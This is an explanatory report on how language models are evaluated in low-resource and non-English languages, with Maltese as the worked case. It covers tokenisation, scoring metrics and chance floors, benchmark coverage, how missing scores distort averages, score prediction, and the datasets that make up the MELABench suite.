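# Evaluating Language Models in Low-Resource and Non-English Languages: Coverage, Unknown Training Languages and Comparability

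## Background: how a language model is tested in a language

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a document, a question or an instruction, it computes which words are likely to come next, and it uses this ability to translate, summarise and hold conversations. Developers commonly describe their models as multilingual, and some list a hundred languages or more. The evidence that a model can handle a language is usually its score on a set of test questions in that language, calculated by a fixed rule. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know how models learn a language, how the questions are presented, what the score counts, and something about the language itself. Maltese, an official language of the European Union for which few tests exist, illustrates most of the difficulties.

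### Training and tokens

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model runs through a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and at every position predicts the next piece of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece $x_t$ that really came next. Nothing in this procedure marks one language off from another. A model can handle Maltese because the corpus contained Maltese, or because what it learned from Italian, Arabic or English carries over, an effect known as cross-lingual transfer.

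Instruction tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less text, made up of example instructions that are each paired with a good answer. A model with pretraining alone may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning makes an answer more likely. The two stages need not cover the same languages, so a model may be pretrained on plenty of Maltese news and then tuned only on English instructions. Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, tested 55 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on eleven Maltese tasks. In every task, the instruction-tuned models did better on average than those with pretraining alone.

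A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A tokeniser, a separate program whose rules the developers fix before pretraining, splits text into tokens from a set vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with a vocabulary of single characters or bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text and adds the result to the vocabulary. Frequent words become single tokens, while words from a language that is scarce in the sample stay in fragments. English *has* is typically one token, but its Maltese counterpart *għandha* may take three or four. A Maltese text therefore takes more computation to process than its English equivalent and uses more of the limited input that a model can take at once. Micallef and Borg cite earlier work on 70 languages which found that tokenisers poorly suited to a language,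 along with a shortage of pretraining text, hurt results in languages with little data.

### Prompts and tasks

Each test item is inserted into a fixed template to make the prompt given to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the item, while a one-shot prompt also includes one solved example, in the same format, before the item. The example influences only that answer and doesn't change the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled examples of a single task. In the Maltese tests, adding one example improved results on all the tasks that required writing, but results on the others were mixed. Micallef and Borg ran Belebele, a reading test with 900 questions in Maltese, only zero-shot because it has no training or validation set to take an example from.

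Tasks differ in what the model has to produce. In a discriminative task, it chooses from a fixed list of labels. For example, the tester might give the model the sentence *Il-film kien tajjeb ħafna* ("The film was very good") and ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the tester can add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to each label's tokens after the prompt and take the label with the highest total as the answer.

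A generative task requires the model to write text. If the task is to translate "Mario wrote a letter" into Maltese, a good answer is *Mario kiteb ittra*, and the model has to produce the right words, verb form and spelling. In a language the model barely knows, this is much harder than choosing a label. A reader who knows no Maltese might guess the topic of a news item from *film* or *president*, and a model can use the same kind of clue. Micallef and Borg found that many models scored near zero on the generative tasks, including some that did tolerably well on tasks that required only a label.

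### Scores and the chance floor

Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right. It is easy to understand, but when one label is much more common than the others, a model can score well without telling the labels apart. If 90 of 100 film reviews are positive, a model that answers "positive" every time has an accuracy of 90%.

Macro-averaged F1 guards against this. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the items with that label that the model found. F1 combines them:

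$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The macro average is the unweighted mean of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The lazy model above gets an F1 of about 0.95 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so its macro average is about 0.47.

Tests of generated text usually compare it with a reference, an answer that a person wrote or approved. ChrF measures how much the output and the reference overlap in characters. It calculates precision and recall for character sequences of each length, normally from one to six. It then averages each measure across the lengths and combines the two averages in an F-score that gives recall more weight. If the reference has *kiteb* ("he wrote") and the model writes *kitbu* ("they wrote"), the two share four of five letters, two of four pairs, one of three triples, and nothing longer. A score that compares whole words would give no credit,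 even though the model chose the right verb and got only its form wrong. ChrF is therefore a reasonable choice for languages whose words take many forms, but it still penalises a correct translation that uses different words from the reference.

Every score should also be compared with a floor, the result a model would get with no knowledge of the language. Belebele's questions have four options, so its floor is 25%, and a model that guesses on all 900 questions will score between roughly 22% and 28% about 95% of the time. Many of the models in the Maltese tests scored between 21% and 25%, which is no evidence that they know any Maltese. The best model, mT0-XXL, reached 81.7%. Scores in between are easier to interpret as a share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. For example, one model scored 51.2%, which is about 35% of the way from 25% to 100%.

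The floor for macro-averaged F1 is harder to state, because it depends on how the labels are distributed and how the model guesses. On the two-label Maltese sentiment test, at least seven models scored exactly 26.0 out of 100, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They probably gave every sentence the same label, which would score 26.0 if that label were right for about 35% of the sentences. ChrF has no fixed floor either, because text in the wrong language still earns a few points if it uses the same alphabet.

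### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. The best-known classification of languages on this basis comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes using the number of Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for unlabelled text, and the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues.

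| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri, Greenlandic |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Maltese, Irish, Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese |
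| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages and has practically no labelled or unlabelled data. Class 1 has some unlabelled text but almost no labelled datasets, while class 2 has a few labelled datasets. Class 3 has a strong web presence but too little labelled data to match it. Class 4 has about as much unlabelled text as class 5 but less labelled data.

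The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data exists for it. Joshi and colleagues open their paper by comparing two unnamed official languages. The first has 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in data catalogues, while the second has 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and two catalogue items. Amharic, with 22 million speakers by their count, is in the same data-availability class as Maltese, which has about 400,000.

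Speech alone does not produce a text corpus. Text builds up where people have devices and write in the language, and where schools, offices and newspapers use it. Labelled datasets also require researchers and money. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviewed 150 research papers on what they called low-resource languages and found all these explanations but no agreed definition. Languages in the same resource class can also differ widely. Greenlandic and Cherokee are both in class 1, but Greenlandic has some 50,000 speakers and is the official language of its country, while Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and better digital support. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists papers that applied the low-resource label even to Chinese, Arabic and Japanese.

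The six classes also predate large language models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adopts them, counting classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, but acknowledges that they may no longer fit. Wikipedia is also a doubtful measure of how much text a language has. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes revising the classes by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. In Maltese, for example, Wikipedia supplies 1.89 million of the roughly 467 million tokens in the main written corpus, less than 1%, according to Borg in *Language Data and Language Technologies Research in Malta*.

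Basque belongs to class 4, with Russian and Korean, yet some authors still call it low-resource, with some justification. *Report on the Maltese Language* (Rosner and Borg, 2022) includes a comparison of European languages by their share of the entries in the European Language Grid, a catalogue that then held more than 11,500 datasets and tools. Basque's share was just above 3%, and languages below 3% were counted as having "weak or no support".

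### Maltese

Maltese and Irish were the only official EU languages that fell below that mark. Maltese descends from the Arabic of medieval Sicily and is the only Semitic language with official EU status. It has borrowed many words from Italian and English, and some from French. It is written in the Latin alphabet with a few additional letters, such as *ġ*, *ħ* and *ż*. One of Borg's examples shows the mixture: *Il-karozza Porsche tal-2022 għandha speed fenomenali*, "The 2022 Porsche has phenomenal speed". The article, the word for "of" and the verb are Arabic in origin, *karozza* and *fenomenali* are Italian, and *speed* is English.

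Maltese has a Semitic grammar. Its words combine a root of consonants with vowels placed between and around them, so *kiteb*, *ktibt* and *kitbu* ("he wrote", "I wrote", "they wrote") all come from k-t-b. This is awkward for a tokeniser. English *walked* and *walking* share the string *walk*, which can become a token, but vowels break up the Maltese root, so no single token can hold the root alone. Loanwords are easier, since a model with good Italian and English will recognise many of them. The score on a test full of loanwords may therefore overstate how well a model knows Maltese.

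Malta also shows, on a small scale, how a living language can have little written text. *Language Report Maltese* (Rosner and Borg, 2023) cites a 2021 survey in which 97% of the population gave Maltese as their mother tongue, but only about a third used Maltese alone on social media. For formal letters and emails, 54% preferred English, while 20% preferred Maltese. At the time of the report, the Maltese Wikipedia had some 4,400 content pages, compared with 6.5 million in English.

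Micallef and Borg describe Maltese as the official EU language with the lowest Digital Language Equality score. Gaspari, Grützner-Zahn, Rehm and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Language Equality*, describe the metric's two parts. The technological score adds up weighted points for every dataset and tool in the European Language Grid that supports the language, regardless of their size or quality. The contextual score, from 0 to 1, covers conditions such as funding, education, the economy and the number of speakers. In the contextual ranking of February 2023, Maltese again came last among the official EU languages, just behind Irish.

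Suppose a developer reports that a new model scores 70% in Maltese and 80% in Italian. The Maltese score may rest on a single dataset and a single kind of task. This would not be unusual. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 benchmarks, found that 36% of the languages they covered appeared in only one benchmark. The model may have trained on a great deal of Maltese, on almost none, or on the test questions themselves, and many developers do not say. The two scores may also not be comparable, since the ten-point gap could reflect a clumsy translation of the questions or a different way of marking the answers rather than weaker Maltese.

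## Coverage: which languages are tested, and how thoroughly

A Maltese score from a single dataset does not show how the model would do on other tasks in Maltese, or whether a second test of the same task would give the same result. This is a problem of coverage, which can be pictured as a three-dimensional table of languages, tasks and models. Each cell holds the number of independent datasets on which someone has tested that model on that task in that language, and most cells hold zero.

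A zero can occur because no dataset exists for that language and task, which leaves the cell empty for every model, or because a dataset exists but nobody has run the model on it and published the result. Building a dataset takes money and speakers of the language, whereas running a model on an existing one takes only computing time.

### What a language count hides

Announcements tend to summarize a benchmark's coverage by its number of languages, which doesn't show how many of them each task covers. XTREME, a suite from 2020, has nine tasks and 40 languages. Barth and Rehm (2025) point out in *Multilingual European Language Models* that not every task covers all 40 languages, so only some tasks allow a comparison across most of them.

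Coverage has four properties, and a suite can be strong in one and weak in the others. Breadth is the number of languages with at least one dataset, whatever the task. Range is the number of tasks tested in a given language. Replication is the number of independent datasets for the same task in the same language. Diversity is how much the languages differ in family, script and structure.

Breadth is the easiest of these to increase, because one automated project can add hundreds of languages, though with only one task in each. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic tests, mentions MultiWikiQA, a reading test for which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions from Wikipedia articles in 306 languages.

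Whether a second test counts as replication depends on how independent it is of the first. Maltese has both the reading test Belebele and the translation test FLORES-200, but Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200, so a model that has trouble with their vocabulary will probably do badly on both. Icelandic has two different machine translations of ARC-Challenge, a set of English science questions. If a model scored the same on both, errors in one translation would be unlikely to explain the result, though both versions would still share any fault in the English original. Maltese sentiment tests offer a better example of replication. *SentiMalti* (2026) adds 2,327 sentences from YouTube, Reddit and Facebook, labelled positive, negative or neutral. The older Maltese sentiment test has only two labels, so scores on the two are not directly comparable, but if the same models lead on both,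 there is more reason to trust their lead.

A test that covers more languages can be less diverse. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) compares tests for models that handle images as well as text, and scores each test by how much its languages differ in structure. ArtELingo-28, with 28 languages, is among the most diverse at 72.0, while the 36 languages of XM3600 are much more alike. Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan and Italian, for example, are so similar that testing a model in all four adds little to testing it in one.

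### The 2026 audit

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal, Kodali and Sitaram measured most of these properties for 51 benchmarks, which they found through literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories. They used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 to extract each benchmark's datasets, and the languages of each dataset, from its paper. The model also extracted whether the items were translations, whether native speakers had annotated them, and whether the content suited the local culture, with a confidence rating and a supporting passage for each of these judgments. The researchers checked and corrected the results by hand. They took language families and scripts from Glottolog, a catalogue of languages, and resource classes from Joshi and colleagues.

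Of the 51 benchmarks, 22 are wholly or partly collections of older datasets. The researchers therefore counted each dataset once per language, even if several benchmarks contain it. This left 242 datasets in 219 languages.

Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. Other languages appear in only one, so nobody can check a result against a second test. The audit puts the share of these languages at 36%, but it could be as low as 22%. Uppadhyay and colleagues also give the figure as "48 of 219 languages (37%)", but 48 of 219 is 22%, and 36% would be about 79 languages. Since 48 is 37% of roughly 130, the percentages may be left over from an earlier version of the data with fewer languages.

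The gap in the range of tasks is wider. The audit places ten languages in the top resource class, where Joshi and colleagues had seven, and these have a median of 14 task categories out of 15. The 160 languages in classes 0 to 2, which include Maltese, typically have one to three, all in a single benchmark. In class 0, translation makes up 29% of dataset-language pairs, and sentiment and other classification another 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each. Good results in one of these languages usually show that a model can translate sentences or classify texts, but are little evidence that it can follow an instruction or refuse a dangerous request.

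Even when a language is listed as covered, the coverage may be thinner than it seems. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined only the Hausa, Swahili or French portions of 20 multilingual safety datasets, checking where the text came from, who had labelled it, how much the labellers agreed, and whether outsiders could obtain and use it. The coverage claimed for a whole dataset routinely did not hold for the individual language.

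Uppadhyay and colleagues count 62 languages from Sub-Saharan Africa, 45 from Europe, 43 from South Asia, 14 from the Americas, nine from Central Asia and two from Oceania, which has more than 1,400 living languages. In their abstract, they describe the Americas and Central Asia, as well as Oceania, as "near-zero", which seems inconsistent with counts of 14 and nine. For the Americas, the depth of testing partly justifies the phrase. The region's 14 languages have 23 combinations of dataset and language, fewer than two each, while those of Sub-Saharan Africa have 543, or almost nine each.

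The languages are also spread unevenly across families. Indo-European accounts for 83 of the 219. Atlantic-Congo, the family of Swahili and Yoruba, comes next with 39, almost entirely because of benchmarks devoted to Africa. Austroasiatic, which includes Vietnamese and Khmer, has three, and Quechuan has two. Japonic has only one, but Japanese has few relatives that could be tested.

The choice of benchmarks affects all these figures. Fifteen of the 51 are specifically for Indian languages, which helps to explain why Hindi is near the top. The list omits several large suites and the Maltese benchmark of Micallef and Borg. A different selection would probably still show a few languages with many datasets and many languages with few, but the exact shares could change considerably. The table is even emptier along the third dimension. In a comparison of 23 recent model releases with multilingual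 datasets, 93% of the cells were blank.

It is not safe to assume that a model works well in a language it hasn't been tested on. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several leading multilingual models in 61 languages and found notable gaps between the languages the models were supposed to cover and those they handled well.

### The large suites, and which include Maltese

Regional suites cover only one part of the world but offer more tasks per language. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 datasets for 15 tasks in 64 African languages. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) reported results for Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Filipino. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report from a Southeast Asian model's developers, describes an updated version of SEA-HELM that adds languages and covers culture and knowledge more broadly. Native speakers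 help plan and build the benchmark's datasets.

EuroEval covered 18 European languages in March 2026. According to its release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of euroeval*, it added European Portuguese in 2025 with seven official datasets, one each for recognising names, summarising, judging grammar, classifying sentiment, reading comprehension, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Four of the datasets were machine translations. Portuguese gained a good range of tasks at once, but no task had a second official dataset to check results against.

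Other suites cover more languages and fewer tasks. INCLUDE collects questions from local exams in 44 languages. Cohere's *Global MMLU* translates MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and covers 42 languages, or 23 in its smaller "Lite" version. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) examines EU20, a set of five English benchmarks machine-translated into 20 official EU languages. OpenGPT-X's *European LLM Leaderboard* covers 21 European languages and lists Irish, Maltese and Croatian as missing.

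Two newer tests cover more of the EU's languages. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department announced EU MMLU, which has more than 1,000 questions translated by people (Slator, 2026). The first release covers 16 of the 24 official languages, and the department plans to add the rest. *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) introduces European-IFEval, which tests in 50 European languages and regional varieties whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The researchers preferred versions by native speakers or professional translators, and used versions translated and adapted by a language model only where nothing better existed, as with Maltese.

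| Suite | Languages | What it tests | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroBench | 64 African | 15 tasks | No |
| SEA-HELM (2025) | 5 in Southeast Asia | Several tasks, including generation and instruction following | No |
| EuroEval | 18 European | About seven tasks | Unconfirmed |
| INCLUDE | 44, of which 15 European | Exam knowledge | No |
| Global MMLU | 42, of which 11 European | Exam knowledge | No |
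| EU20 | 20 official EU | Five translated benchmarks | No |
| EU MMLU | 16 official EU | Exam knowledge | Unconfirmed |
| European-IFEval | 50 European | Instruction following | Yes |
| Belebele | 122 worldwide | Reading comprehension | Yes |

The two suites that certainly include Maltese test it on only one task each. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) argues more generally that existing suites either are regional or cover low-resource languages thinly. It counts 16 datasets and 70 languages in MEGA (2023), and 22 datasets and 83 languages in its successor, MEGAVERSE. Even suites of that size can include only one or two tests for a given language.

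### What gaps do to an average

Developers and leaderboards often summarise a model's multilingual results as a mean. If $T_m$ is the set of languages in which someone has tested model $m$, and $s_{m\ell}$ is its score in language $\ell$, the mean is

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in T_m} w_\ell \, s_{m\ell}}{\sum_{\ell \in T_m} w_\ell},$$

where the weights $w_\ell$ are all 1 for a plain mean. The trouble is that $T_m$ can differ between models. Here is an invented example:

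| | Spanish | Italian | Basque | Maltese | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 80 | – | – | 82.0 |
| Model B | 86 | 83 | 64 | 59 | 73.0 |

Model B scores higher than Model A in each of the two languages that both developers tested, averaging 84.5 to A's 82.0. B's overall mean is nine points lower than A's only because its developer also tested it in Basque and Maltese. A developer who wants a high average therefore has a reason to leave such languages out.

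Counting only shared languages corrects the ranking here, but it discards B's results in Basque and Maltese. With dozens of models, the shared set shrinks towards English and a few other large languages, and low-resource languages drop out first. Missing scores are a general problem in evaluation. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) describes them as increasingly common, partly because large models are expensive to run on every task.

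A plain mean over a fixed list of languages measures how well a model does, on average, in a language drawn at random from the list. *SEA-HELM* gives one model 65.1 in Indonesian, 64.2 in Vietnamese, 59.9 in Thai, 59.6 in Tamil and 67.2 in Filipino, for an average of 63.2. The suite first adjusts each score for random guessing, then combines tasks into broader competencies, competencies into a language score, and language scores into the regional average. In a flat mean over datasets, a language with 30 datasets would count 30 times as much as a language with one. Averaging within each language first gives languages equal weight, but a single small, noisy Maltese dataset would then count as much as 30 Hindi ones.

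A mean weighted by number of speakers instead measures how well a model serves a speaker drawn at random. With about 480 million speakers of Spanish, 65 million of Italian, 750,000 of Basque and 400,000 of Maltese, model A scores 83.5 and model B 85.6. This ranks the models correctly, but only because the missing languages have almost no weight. If B scored zero in Maltese, its weighted mean would fall by 0.04 points. Even within the EU, fewer than 0.5% of people can hold a conversation in Maltese, according to a 2024 survey summarised in languageknowledge.eu's *Maltese in Europe*. A speaker-weighted mean is therefore a reasonable guide to total benefit but nearly useless for detecting failure in a small language.

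The worst-language score is more sensitive to such failures because it measures how well a model works for users of its weakest tested language. Model A gets 80 and model B 59. Testing another language can only lower this score or leave it unchanged, so it penalizes thorough testing even more than the plain mean does and makes sense only when every model is tested on the same languages. It is also noisy, since the lowest of many scores is often low partly by chance.

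Imputation means filling the empty cells with estimates. Model A trails B by two points in Spanish and three in Italian, so a simple method would assume that it trails by 2.5 points everywhere. That puts A at 61.5 in Basque and 56.5 in Maltese, and its mean falls to 70.5, below B's 73.0. This necessarily agrees with the ranking on the shared languages, because the method copied the gap from them. But if A's developer had trained it on a large amount of Basque and Maltese, it might really have scored 75 and 72. Its true mean would then be 77.75, and A would be the better model over the four languages. An imputed mean is what the average would be if every cell were full and the assumption used to fill them were correct.

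Another option is to average ranks instead of scores. *EuroBERT* (2025), which introduces a family of European models, groups models in each language by statistically significant differences, then averages each model's rank across languages. This shows which model wins most often but ignores the size of its lead, so a narrow win in Spanish can offset a large loss in Maltese.

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, recommend reporting results for each language instead of relying on one multilingual average. This is right for anyone who needs a model for a particular language, such as Maltese, but it doesn't help with languages that haven't been tested.

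### Predicting untested cells

Building a dataset for every task in every language would be expensive, and nobody is likely to do it, but patterns in existing scores might allow good estimates of the missing ones. In 2021, *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* trained a predictor on models' scores in languages that had tests. The predictor worked well for filling gaps among languages already in the data, but the paper warned that it might need improvement for languages it had never seen. Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets*, noted that most tasks then had test sets in fewer than 20 languages, while models supported about 100. They tried prediction on four tasks and found that it often gave reliable estimates.

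Enevoldsen and colleagues provide stronger and more recent evidence. They took 100 templates for school arithmetic problems, which native speakers translated and adapted into 15 languages, and generated 20 versions of each with different details. This produced 30,000 problems with the same underlying mathematics in every language. They then fitted a model of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{x}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} + u,$$

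where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The vector $\mathbf{x}$ contains facts about the language model, such as its size and whether it reasons before answering, and facts about the language, such as its number of pages in Common Crawl and its structural distance from English. The coefficients $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ give the effect of each. The term $u$ stands for adjustments for the particular language model, language, problem and combination of model and language. One result of the fit is that a model with 32 billion weights performs in Marathi about as well as one with 10 billion does in English.

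To test the method, they removed one language at a time, refitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing scores. They could predict the average difficulty of an unseen language to within 3.2 percentage points. The error in predicting a particular model's score in that language was 5.98 points, 39% lower than with a naive average. When they added results on just ten templates in the missing language, the error fell to 4.19 points. Ten translated templates are therefore surprisingly informative, since even a test with all 100 has a standard error of 2.29 points.

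The method is much better for ranking languages than for choosing between models. The language features explain 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models fare in particular languages. The second kind of variation matters to someone choosing a model for Estonian, where several large models did far worse than the equation predicted. The equation also failed in English for Apertus-70B, an open model that scored 23% when its size and the language's resources implied 75%. In the invented example, A and B are 2.5 points apart on their shared languages, so a prediction with an error of six points is too imprecise to show which is better in Maltese.

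More seriously, predictions are likely to be weakest for the languages with the least data, which is where people most need them. Page counts, one of the inputs, become unreliable for these languages. The European Commission puts Maltese at 0.03% of Common Crawl, a share so small that pages in the wrong language or full of unusable text can distort the count considerably. Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that both problems are worse for low-resource languages. None of their 15 languages is much like Maltese, either. Icelandic shows that the method can handle a language with about 300,000 speakers, but the only Semitic language in the set is Arabic, which has a different script from Maltese and far more text. Page counts and distance from English also don't account for how much a model's knowledge of Italian might help it with Italian loanwords in Maltese.

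The published error rates probably make prediction look more reliable than it is for untested languages. Researchers can calculate an error only for a language that has a test, and languages with plenty of text and willing translators are more likely to have one. Untested languages tend to have less of both. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose school arithmetic because it depends little on culture, and they caution that success at it is not evidence of general ability in a language. An accurate forecast of a model's arithmetic in Maltese would also not show how well it can summarise a news story or answer a formal letter in that language.

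## Assembling a test suite for a language with few datasets: Maltese

Forecasting missing scores still requires some real tests, and Maltese had only a few scattered ones. The previous Maltese benchmark had four tasks: labelling parts of speech, parsing sentence structure, finding names, and classifying sentiment. Borg described it in 2025 as very small and mostly syntactic, with little that tested meaning.

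Its replacement, MELABench, is the source of the Maltese results given so far. Micallef and Borg surveyed the Maltese datasets that were already public and kept 11, six discriminative and five generative. Only the sentiment test carried over from the old benchmark. One or both of the researchers had helped to make four of the 11: the two news datasets, the corrected version of OPUS-100, and WebNLG.

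| Dataset | What the model has to do | Source of the text | Test items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Choose positive or negative | Online posts | 433 | Macro F1 |
| SIB-200 | Choose one of seven topics | FLORES-200 | 204 | Macro F1 |
| Taxi1500 | Choose the topic of a verse | The Bible | 111 | Macro F1 |
| News Categories | Choose one or more topics | Maltese news | 2,297 | Macro F1 |
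| MultiEURLEX | Choose one or more topics | EU law | 5,000 | Macro F1 |
| Belebele | Answer a question on a passage | FLORES-200 | 900 | Accuracy |
| OPUS-100 (corrected) | Translate from English | Mixed translated texts | 2,000 | ChrF |
| FLORES-200 | Translate from English | Wikimedia sites | 1,012 | ChrF |
| WebNLG | Turn a list of facts into sentences | Wikimedia data | 1,778 | ChrF |
| EUR-Lex-Sum | Summarise a legal document | EU law | 188 | Rouge-L |
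| News Headlines | Write a headline | Maltese news | 3,811 | Rouge-L |

Rouge-L, the score for the last two tasks, is based on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Reusing a dataset takes much less work than building one, but the dataset's faults come with it. OPUS-100 had inconsistencies that the Maltese researchers had to fix. WebNLG has 13,211 Maltese training examples, all of them noisy machine translations. The noise mostly harms the small models that Micallef and Borg fine-tuned on these examples for comparison. Their fine-tuned mT5-Small scored 31.6 on WebNLG, below the 36.0 of Aya-101, a prompted model with 13 billion weights. On OPUS-100, where it had a million translated sentences to train on, the same small model beat Aya-101 by 75.9 to 56.6. Micallef and Borg write that prompted models did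 worse than fine-tuned ones on every task but sentiment, but their WebNLG scores show another exception, and the most likely reason is the poor training data.

EUR-Lex-Sum's documents are so long that many models can process only part of one. About half of the models scored zero without an example, and those scores may have little to do with how well the models handle Maltese.

### How many independent tests there are

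FLORES-200 contains 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide), with professional translations into about 200 languages. Its makers released 2,009 of the sentences. MELABench uses 1,012 of these as a translation test, and two of its other tasks also draw on the released text.

One is *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Four of its authors, all native English speakers, assigned a topic to each of 2,009 English sentences. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, two of them labelled a sentence about the heart as the main organ of the circulatory system as science, and two labelled it as health. Majority votes settled most labels, and the lead annotator decided the 314 disputed cases. The team then removed sentences without a clear topic and several small or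 confusing categories, which left 1,004 sentences in seven topics. They copied the English labels onto the translations, so nobody had to read Maltese to make the Maltese test.

Even in English, GPT-4 scored only 76.6% on SIB-200 when Adelani and colleagues prompted it without examples in 2023. Some of the points a model loses in Maltese are therefore probably due to debatable labels or the prompt, so it is fairer to read its Maltese score alongside its English one.

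The other is Belebele. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) took 488 passages from FLORES-200 and commissioned 900 multiple-choice questions in English. To prevent models from answering by matching words, they ran automatic checks that removed about 20% of the questions in the final round. A simple classifier that used only which words occurred, not their order, scored 28% on the finished set, close to chance. Translators then translated the questions and answers into each language while consulting the FLORES translation of the passage, so that the wording would match.

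Three of the 11 tasks therefore use the same Maltese translations. If a FLORES translator picked an odd Maltese word, it could lead to a wrong answer in Belebele, obscure the topic of a sentence in SIB-200, and lower a model's score in the translation test for using a better word.

The five models with the highest SIB-200 scores are all among the top six on Belebele. The shared text may have contributed to this, but strong models would tend to lead on both tests anyway. The translation test uses the same text but gave a very different result for one of these models. Gemma 2 Instruct 9B, an open model from Google, came first on both SIB-200 and Belebele but scored 0.0 when translating FLORES sentences without an example. It scored 52.4 with one example, so the zero came from the way the prompt worked and not from a lack of Maltese ability.

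News Categories and News Headlines also overlap, since they come from the same paper and news corpus, and MultiEURLEX and EUR-Lex-Sum both use EU legal documents. Counting each shared source once reduces the 11 datasets to seven sources. The number may be lower still, because the collection behind OPUS-100 also includes EU documents. Only the sentiment and news tasks clearly use text first written in Maltese, and translated text can differ from original Maltese in ways that affect a test.

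The tasks are also unevenly distributed. Four of the six discriminative ones classify topics, and two of the five generative ones are translation. Micallef and Borg average the discriminative and generative tasks separately, then take the mean of the two averages as the overall score. Topic classification makes up a third of that score, translation a fifth, and the three FLORES-based tasks 27%. Reading comprehension, with a single dataset, makes up 8%.

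These weights affect the size of the lead at the top of the ranking. Without examples, Aya-101 leads mT0-XXL by 41.7 to 35.1. Leaving out the two translation tests changes the scores to 35.6 and 33.5, which cuts the lead from 6.6 points to 2.1. Micallef and Borg point out that when developers include Maltese in instruction tuning, they often use only translation data. A benchmark with a lot of translation therefore gives more weight to the task that models are most likely to have been trained on in Maltese.

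Most of the text is news, EU law or material from Wikimedia sites, and one small test uses the Bible. Only the sentiment posts resemble the Maltese that people write to each other. No test in the suite covers arithmetic, following instructions or refusing dangerous requests.

### What small test sets can resolve

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so a score on it has a margin of error. For accuracy, the 95% margin is about

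$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of items. The margin is widest when $p$ is 50%. The last column below gives the gap between two models at that level that would be statistically significant if each had answered its own random sample of questions.

| Items | Example | Margin for one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
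| 111 | Taxi1500 | 9.3 points | 13.2 points |
| 204 | SIB-200 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 433 | Sentiment | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 900 | Belebele | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 2,297 | News Categories | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | MultiEURLEX | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Of these tests, only Belebele reports accuracy. The others report macro F1, so their margins are approximate, and often too narrow when some labels are rare. The SIB-200 test set, for example, has only 17 sentences about geography, and missing one lowers that label's recall by almost six points. A bootstrap gives a better estimate. The tester draws 204 items at random from the 204 in the test, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this at least a thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of these scores is the margin. The same procedure works for ChrF and Rouge-L.

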